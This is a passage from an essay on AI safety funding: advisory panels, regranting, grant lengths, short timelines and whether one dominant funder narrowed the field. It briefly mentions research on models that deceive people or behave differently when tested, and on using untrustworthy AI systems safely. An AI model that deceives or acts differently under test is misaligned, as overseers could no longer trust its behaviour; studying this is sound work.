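Some of the confusion was about a new panel of nine outside organisations, which the company asked for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says that the company at first wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants, when it could only advise. Four members agreed to be named. Three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, had received SFF grant recommendations in 2025, so some panel members were probably judging organisations that compete with them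 for money.

Even advice of this kind weakens the main advantage of the S-process. An unpopular applicant used to need one enthusiastic evaluator, but now she also needs to avoid serious objections from the company and perhaps from its advisers. This is a reasonable safeguard against campaigns that might do harm. The company says it doesn't want to support work that would "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse" or people who advocate violence, which suggests that it was more worried about campaigning than about unusual research. But in October SFF also withdrew its recommendation for an independent researcher because it objected to his public statements. What an SFF grantee says outside her work can therefore affect how far ahead she can plan.

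### Regranting and fast small grants

Regranting means giving other people a budget to make grants at their own discretion. SFF does this with about 40 "Speculators", who each have roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away before the main round. Resolution will regrant a small part of its money from Coefficient. On Manifund's platform, regrantors decide independently and in public, sometimes within days. By November 2026, the platform had moved about $7 million to 167 projects that year, an average of about $42,000 each.

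A regrantor can fund someone she knows who has no record that a large funder would recognise. But people tend to know others like themselves, so having many regrantors widens the range of research only if they know different people.

BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, is even faster. Applying for a grant of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. BlueDot also pays up to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity, or to start a project in either field. Its grants for new projects last 6 to 12 months.

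Grants that are easy to apply for attract a lot of competition. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round of grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and 581 people and groups applied. Reviewers endorsed 91 of the applications, but there was only enough money to fund 33. At least for small grants, this round lacked money rather than ideas that reviewers thought worth trying.

A small grant gives someone enough time to find out whether an idea is promising, but rarely enough to develop it. BlueDot introduces the people behind new projects to funders including Coefficient and Longview. These introductions help people continue their projects, but also give them a reason to choose ideas those funders are likely to want.

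A few schemes pay for results instead. SFF offers $5 million to $20 million to whoever gets leading AI companies to inspect one another's security. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing research. Prizes let researchers choose any method, but a researcher without savings can't live on money she might win in two years.

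### Hits-based giving and the length of grants

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, argued for accepting many failures, an approach he called "hits-based giving". He compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes pay for everything else, so he was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough. He thought that demanding strong evidence or expert agreement would rule out many of the best opportunities, and he wanted few people involved in each decision.

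Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $5 million, each with an independent 10% chance of producing something worth $100 million. It spends $100 million and can expect $200 million in benefits on average, with a 12% chance of getting nothing. Each grantee, however, has a 90% chance of failure. As Manso's model predicts, she is much more likely to accept those odds if failure won't end her funding.

Coefficient's decisions increasingly fit Karnofsky's advice. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, Coefficient approved $10 million for his institute, which will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. For its largest grants to founders, however, it asks for "a meaningful likelihood of success", which could still mean 10% or 20%. Some caution is sensible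 when a single grant may cost $200 million.

The lengths of the grants fit less well.

| Grant or scheme | Size | Length | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | About $200,000 on average | Up to 3 years | Applicant |
| Leverhulme centre, Cambridge | £10 million | 10 years | The centre |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | From computing credits to a new organisation | 6–24 months for a typical project | Applicant, within 21 areas |
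| Schmidt Sciences and others, multi-agent safety | Up to $1 million | 1–2 years | Applicant, within the topic |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | Redwood |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | Epoch |
| Project Tailwind, first stage | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | Founder |
| Project Tailwind, second stage | $2 million–$20 million | 18–36 months | Founder |
| BlueDot, new projects | $20,000–$200,000 | 6–12 months | Applicant |

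The schemes described here are a selection of those that announce their terms. The main public lists of grants are much better for studying size than length. Coefficient's main AI fund listed 189 grants in 2025, averaging $1.7 million, and 75 by November 2026, averaging $3.2 million. SFF lists recipients, amounts and purposes but no end dates. To find out whether AI safety grants are getting longer as well as larger, researchers could collect the terms that funders mention in individual announcements and track repeat grants, as Shekhtman and colleagues did with tax forms.

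HHMI's investigators began to outperform comparable scientists only after four or five years, by which time every recent grant in the table would have ended. The comparison is a little unfair, because an experiment on a language model can take days while one on mice can take months. Renewals also extend funding beyond a single grant. Coefficient had supported Epoch for four years before it promised three more, and large organisations often have other donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among its backers.

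A founder with her first 9-month grant has much less security. Coefficient invites her to apply for more after three months if her idea is going well, which helps a promising project grow quickly. But under Manso's theory, funders who want exploration shouldn't reward early success. Founders who aren't doing well at three months keep the rest of their first grant, so the pressure to show early success is fairly mild. It would be milder if Coefficient also promised a second chance to founders whose first idea failed for good reasons.

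### What short timelines do to the case for long grants

Coefficient Giving argues for moving faster because money today is worth more than money in two years. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so work that takes ten years might come too late. Much more money may also reach the field soon, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it well.

The earlier example of a scientist choosing between two lines of research shows how much the first reason matters. Her familiar line produces one result a year. The new line produces nothing for two years and then an average of 1.6 results a year, so with seven secure years she should explore it. Now suppose that each year there is some chance that transformative AI arrives and makes that year's results and all later ones useless.

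| Chance of arrival each year | Useful results from the familiar line | Useful results from exploring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 5% | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Exploring is the better choice until the chance of transformative AI arriving reaches about 11% a year, which means an even chance of arrival within about six years. A funder who expects it much sooner should favour work that produces results quickly, even if the grant is long, while one who thinks it is probably more than a decade away should still want scientists to explore. The exact threshold depends on the made-up numbers, but reasonable disagreement about AI progress could put two funders on opposite sides of it.

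AI tools could also shorten the research itself. Resolution argues that the best AI systems can already make useful progress on theory. If AI doubled the speed of both lines of work, a three-year grant would cover what used to take six years. Exploring the new line would then yield an average of 6.4 results, compared with 6 from the familiar line, so three years would be long enough to make exploring worthwhile. Hiring people and deciding which questions matter probably won't speed up as much.

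A stronger argument for long grants is that the forecasts may be wrong. Coefficient says it is uncertain about them, and that most of its work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes much longer to arrive. One of its teams plans specifically for the next few years, while its other AI teams are meant to hedge across different arrival dates. If nearly every grant ended within three years, the field could reach the mid-2030s with few people who had spent long enough on a difficult idea to know whether it worked.

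Urgency is also a better reason to spend money soon than to keep grants short. A researcher with seven years of secure funding can start an ambitious project immediately, and may be more willing to do so than someone who has to reapply next year. If transformative AI arrives in year three, she and the funder can agree on a new use for the remaining money. The main drawback of a long grant is that the funder can't easily move the money when a better opportunity appears, which is a serious problem in a field that changes this fast.

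That cost needn't be large for a funder of Coefficient's size. Promising 100 researchers $150,000 a year each for seven years would cost $105 million, slightly less than the unconditional part of Resolution's grant. The researchers could apply separately for computing power and staff, so Coefficient could still adjust most of its spending to the latest developments in AI.

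## Whether concentrated funding has narrowed AI safety research

A seven-year grant with no set topic doesn't help a researcher whose subject the funder won't support. In AI safety, that researcher has few other large philanthropic funders to ask, since Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the main funders' money in 2025. Its dominance has probably left gaps at the edges of the field, in subjects its main donors wanted to avoid, and seems to have delayed the growth of technical research. There is much less evidence that it caused the field's biggest change, the shift from philosophy and mathematics to experiments on AI models.

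### What would count as narrowing

A field's agenda has narrowed if it works on a smaller range of questions than it would under other funding. A subject's shrinking share of the field isn't enough to show this. If a field of 50 researchers, 30 of them theorists, grows to 1,000, 60 of them theorists, then theory falls from 60% of the field to 6% even though twice as many people work on it. The field has narrowed only if the 60 theorists cover fewer questions than the 30 did, or if other funders would have paid for many more theorists.

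Published papers could show how many subjects have at least a few people working on them and how evenly researchers are spread across those subjects, but not what the field would have studied with other donors. The best evidence on that comes from when a funder arrives, leaves or changes its priorities while the science stays much the same. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, changed its priorities on several subjects in 2024.

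### One funder or five

Having more funders might make a sound but unusual idea more likely to get support. If each funder has a 30% chance of backing the idea, a single funder will miss it 70% of the time, while five funders who decide independently will all miss it only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

By the same arithmetic, having more funders also makes a bad project more likely to be funded. If five funders decide independently and each has a 5% chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one backs it is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides for everyone, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse.

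| Independent funders | Chance that a sound but unusual idea gets money | Chance that a harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 10% |
| 5 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 97% | 40% |

Going from one funder to five raises the sound idea's chance of being funded by 53 percentage points and the harmful project's by 18. If the two kinds of proposal are equally common, the extra funders do more good than harm unless a harmful project does more than three times as much damage as a sound one does good. Going from five to ten adds another 18 points for the harmful project but only 14 for the sound idea, because most sound ideas already have a backer by then.

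A field can keep much of the benefit of having several funders by requiring two backers out of five for projects that might do damage. A sound idea then has a 47% chance of being funded and a harmful one about 2%, both better than with one funder deciding alone. Ordinary research would still need only one backer.

Most technical research can't do enough harm to justify extra caution, but political work sometimes can. In *The Flood*, an essay on AI safety money in American politics, Leicht argues that conspicuous spending by the industry has already discouraged some candidates from talking about AI. When one donor makes a mistake of that kind, it makes the subject harder for everyone else to raise.

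### When funders think alike

Those figures assume that funders decide independently. The next table shows how a sound idea's chances of being funded change when they don't. In the third column, all the funders follow the same adviser half the time and decide independently the rest of the time. In the last column, they all reject the same half of the sound but unusual ideas without considering them, and each funder has a 60% chance of backing any idea in the other half.

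| Funders | Independent | Same adviser half the time | Shared belief rules out half the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 57% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 64% | 50% |

If five funders share an adviser half the time, they catch about as many good ideas as two independent funders. A shared belief is worse, because even a thousand funders who held it would miss half of the good ideas. But sharing an adviser also lowers the chance that at least one of the five backs a harmful project, from 23% to 14%.

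Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, according to Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). Manifund's guide shows that several of them work with more than one funder. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund, which Caleb Parikh advises, and both are evaluators for Lightcone Commons. Coefficient Giving's staff advise more than 20 individual donors, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

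Evaluators at the same fund can disagree about which work to support. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, for example, one three-person track supplied nearly all the money recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Still, AI safety probably has fewer independent funders than the number of funders suggests.

### From 67% to 6%

A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 seems to show a large narrowing of the field. Its compiler collected 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organisations, papers, laws and grants, and sorted them into 18 areas of work. One group of areas, "foundations and strategy", covers philosophical work on humanity's future, the mathematical theory of agents, research on how AI could learn human values, and forecasting. Its share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety rose to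 about 60%.

These percentages represent very few events. The first period has only nine events, so 67% is six of them, and the last has 82, not counting grants, so 6% is about five. Five events in two and a half years is three times the earlier annual rate, which looks more like slow growth than decline. That comparison is shaky, though, because the compiler searched recent years in much more detail and warns that the counts partly reflect the effort spent collecting them.

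The events also differ too much in kind for each topic's share to mean much. Of the 82 recent events, 26 concern governance, but many of those are summits, laws and company promises, which don't reflect a research funder's choice of governance over a topic such as decision theory.

By another measure, the same data suggest that the field has broadened. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index can measure the concentration of topics as well as funders. The recent events score about 1,700, the same as a field with six equally popular topics. The five events from 2005–2012 score 2,800, which corresponds to between three and four equally popular topics. This comparison isn't strong evidence either, because five events can't cover more than five topics.

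Changing names also make it harder to tell whether research has narrowed. Reward modelling, which uses people's judgments of an AI system's behaviour to teach it what they want, has no event on the list after 2017. But a search for papers on the methods that grew out of it found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. The subject disappeared from the list because it had become a standard part of building chatbots.

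The genealogy is also little help in tracing changes back to donors. The number of papers on interpretability, the study of how models produce their answers, rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, yet the compiler found only about $1 million in grants for it. Most of this gap is probably due to incomplete grant data. The compiler recorded 79 grants from all funders over two decades, whereas Manifund counts 189 from one of Coefficient's funds in 2025 alone.

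Some of the older research lost the main institutions where it was done. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which opened in 2005, closed in April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed the university's philosophy faculty, which had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned from technical research to policy and public communication in 2024. Neither change happened simply because Coefficient refused money, though a large donor more interested in theory might have set up replacements.

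### What Good Ventures stopped funding

Good Ventures announced in 2024 that it would stop funding a handful of subjects and, by default, not enter new ones. The subjects it left made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of its giving to any one cause. It said that new subjects had taken more of its leaders' time and energy than planned, and that it wanted to concentrate on work they believed in more strongly. The staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) did not make the decision.

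The subjects, which the notice didn't name, included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp. The closest to AI safety was research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore it, but Good Ventures declined.

Other donors replaced some of the money. In the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a contributor from the research organisation Rethink Priorities reported that the Navigation Fund would support its work on insects until the end of 2026, but that its other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The organisation had raised some money for work on digital minds but had no long-term commitments. Longview Philanthropy has since had a private fund for digital minds, and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic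 lists the welfare of AI systems among its priorities.

In October 2025 Good Ventures again became willing to consider funding research on digital minds, along with more right-of-centre work on AI policy and some research on humanity's long-term future. The gap lasted about a year, and other donors partly filled it. This narrowing was fairly mild, but digital minds was a new subject with few researchers, and some of them could easily have moved to other work during a year without the field's most likely funder.

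The effect on politically awkward work is harder to judge. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, said Open Philanthropy had become very reluctant to fund anything associated with the American right. Others in the forum discussion objected, pointing to its grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and to a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union. The grant to the Union dates from 2021, so it can't show what Good Ventures was willing to fund after 2024. Coefficient itself gave some conservative AI policy groups as an example of good work that might not suit Good Ventures.

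In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, Habryka also argues that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this constrained Open Philanthropy far beyond the subjects Moskovitz stopped funding. He says staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation as well as actually safe. The hosts warn in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* that the interview is one-sided, and Habryka's own organisation had lost its funding.

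Moskovitz has objected to people treating his decision as purely about public relations. He said that each subject takes up his attention and adds stress, and that he remains responsible for what his money supports. He would prefer that donors who care strongly about insects or digital minds lead on those subjects. That is reasonable for one donor, and it would matter little in a field with several donors of his size. In AI safety, it meant that what two people were willing to take on limited what the field's largest grantmaker could support.

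### Researchers who never apply

If Habryka is right, AI safety research lost more than the subjects Good Ventures announced it was leaving, because other researchers will have guessed what the funder disliked and never applied. Evidence from biology suggests that a dominant figure can keep people away without rejecting anyone. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their collaborators then published less in those fields, while other scientists published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of these eminent scientists controlled journals or grant panels when they died, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leader.

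A dominant funder could discourage people in the same way, but its departure can affect newcomers differently from a star researcher's death. After a star dies, the field's grant money is still there for newcomers to win. The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security took away much of that field's money, and recent arrivals were among the first to leave.

Research on concentrated funding usually examines how many scientists share the money, rather than how many funders provide it. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020) reviewed 92 papers in *Concentration or Dispersal of Research Funding?* Most of the arguments they found favoured spreading money more widely, and many studies found that larger grants brought diminishing returns or none. But one funder can spread its money across many small grants, and several funders can all support the same laboratory. The review is therefore a better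 argument against Coefficient giving $160 million to a single organisation than against Coefficient's share of the field's funding.

### A field that recruits its own

Some critics think the field's shared beliefs narrow it more than any funder's decisions do. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues examined the field's web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and human extinction recruit people into the field and also produce the claims about AI that make recruiting seem urgent. If they are right, donors would rarely need to reject proposals that challenge those claims, because few people who might write them would have joined the field.

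In their *Science* editorial *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) object to how the field defines safety. They argue that technical methods alone can't make AI safe, since its effects depend on the institutions that use it. They also think no single group of experts should decide which risks count.

Their criticism applies more to what is called "AI safety" than to AI research as a whole. Researchers also study discrimination and other present harms, often under other names and with money from other funders. Amazon and the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, so a researcher studying biased hiring software didn't have to persuade Moskovitz that it could cause a catastrophe. However, governments that ask AI safety experts for advice may hear less from her, so how the field is defined can matter even when research on both catastrophic risks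 and present harms is funded.

*EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) focuses more on how the field reasons. Rao, a writer with friends throughout the EA movement, thinks its members are good at expressing doubt within a model but bad at doubting the model itself. For example, an evaluator might lower a project's chance of preventing a catastrophe from 10% to 5% without asking whether that probability is the right thing to estimate. An approach from another discipline might then score badly because the evaluation doesn't measure what it offers.

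Rao's description fits Coefficient's call for founders, which automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks, and the S-process, in which evaluators have to turn every opinion into a number. But Rao relies mostly on long acquaintance with the people involved, and he doesn't show that donors who think differently would have found better projects. Holden Karnofsky, in his case for hits-based giving, also allows for ideas that lack strong evidence or expert agreement.

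Leicht worries that new money will make the problem worse. AI safety has only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington, and he thinks most of them follow the same strategy. His example is the response to a draft law from two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state rules on advanced AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many other state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan.

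Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and he accepts that the groups had sensible reasons for opposing it. He is more worried that new donors will find few other organisations able to use their money, so the existing groups will grow and become harder to challenge. His essay is about lobbying, but much the same could happen in research. A donor with $50 million to give this year will find it far easier to expand a laboratory with 60 staff than to find 50 people with their own research ideas.

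### What else changed the field

Much of the new money paid for jobs that hadn't existed before. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient supports, reports that 80% of its former participants work in AI safety and security. BlueDot Impact's courses had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025. When a software engineer takes up interpretability after such a course, the share of theorists in the field falls, even though she hasn't abandoned a theory of agents and no theorist has lost anything.

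Coefficient also backed some unusual ideas early, including Redwood Research's work on using untrustworthy AI systems safely. The UK AI Security Institute now works on the same problem. One large funder can give a new idea more initial support than five smaller ones might.

Better AI models are probably the main reason for the shift towards experiments. The theorists of the 2000s had no capable system to test, whereas researchers can now check whether a model deceives people or behaves differently when it detects a test. Governments don't depend on Moskovitz's money, so their spending offers a rough check on this explanation. The genealogy's compiler classed most of the funding from new institutes in Canada, Australia and the European Union as money for testing models. If funders with other sources of money made a similar choice, the technology probably explains more of the shift than Coefficient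 does. Ahmed and colleagues would reply that governments aren't a fully independent check, because people from the same community have moved into policy jobs.

AI companies probably have more influence over safety research than any donor. They employ many of the researchers and decide who can examine their newest models. Anthropic appears in nine of the genealogy's 82 recent events, more than any other organisation. The companies' influence makes Coefficient less responsible for the field's choices, but it doesn't make the field broader, because companies that sell AI have their own reasons to prefer some questions to others.

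### What Coefficient says it missed

Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies a large share of the field's funding and that other donors can "correct our blind spots and make new bets". It says, for example, that it was slow to act on the view that more capable models had made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was still catching up in 2025. The much smaller Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding such research.

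Staffing was part of the problem. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient, said that it had struggled to hire grantmakers with the right expertise, and that when staff looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. The first problem may have caused the second, since people are less likely to prepare a proposal when the main funder has nobody to read it. One funder's hiring trouble would have mattered much less in a field with several large funders.

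Coefficient's staff estimate that the grants they recommend to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. They were asking for donations, so they had reason to choose a high figure. Many organisations also want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their income, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept another from Good Ventures. This accounts for part of the difference, whether or not the research is unusual. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the field's largest donor has been funding some work while leaving better work unfunded.

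*Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) describes a major shift at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which began to support other funders on a large scale as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted. This should bring the field more money, but it won't correct many blind spots if the new donors mostly follow Coefficient's recommendations. They can still fund projects that Coefficient's staff like and Good Ventures doesn't. Coefficient also recommends Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which advise donors independently.

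### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The donors most able to reduce Coefficient's share made their money from AI. They may fund work that Moskovitz won't, but some may avoid research that threatens the companies they partly own.

Tobacco companies' funding of research is the classic cautionary example. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares their support for universities with that of today's technology companies. In 1986, the tobacco industry's research council claimed more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco, because the council's grantmakers rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. The problem was the studies that went unfunded, which checking the quality of the published papers would not have revealed.

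Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they can't prove technology companies intend to influence academics, because researchers have no records like those that revealed tobacco companies' motives in lawsuits. They argue that the incentives distort research whatever anyone intends. In AI safety, a donor who owns shares in an AI company could fund excellent work on how models reason but none on whether companies should stop building more powerful models.

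Some campaigners think this is already happening. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal is weak evidence of that motive, since Coefficient turns down the vast majority of projects it comes across. But groups that want AI development to stop have good reason to doubt that Anthropic's employees will give them much money.

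Organisations that check AI companies face a more direct conflict of interest. After joining Anthropic, Karnofsky led the development of its new safety policy, published in February 2026. The policy recommends that outside bodies review the safety claims of major AI companies, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best suited to this work. A reviewer that owns no shares in Anthropic could therefore still depend on donations from employees who do.

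Even charities with no connection to Anthropic may come to care about its share price. A law that halved the company's value would cut the value of its founders' pledges by about $59 billion, which gives anyone hoping for a grant a small reason to oppose the law.

Share ownership doesn't determine how someone will give, though. Leicht describes the employees of leading AI companies as an unusual group, deeply convinced of AI's importance and mostly unimpressed by how the American government has handled it. Some may well fund advocacy for stricter rules than an ordinary donor would consider.

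Two funders have tried to limit their financial ties to the AI industry. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient said that by default it and Good Ventures would donate their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The rule gives Coefficient less reason to be lenient toward those companies, but it doesn't cover shares owned by its outside donors. Astralis also avoids conflicts from donors' shares by refusing the industry's money, but this rules out some of the richest potential donors in the field.

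Donors can also reduce this conflict of interest themselves. Once Anthropic's employees are free to sell most of their shares, they could do so before choosing grants. Or they could let people who own no AI shares choose the grants, which would also give the field new decision-makers as long as the employees didn't all pick the same people.
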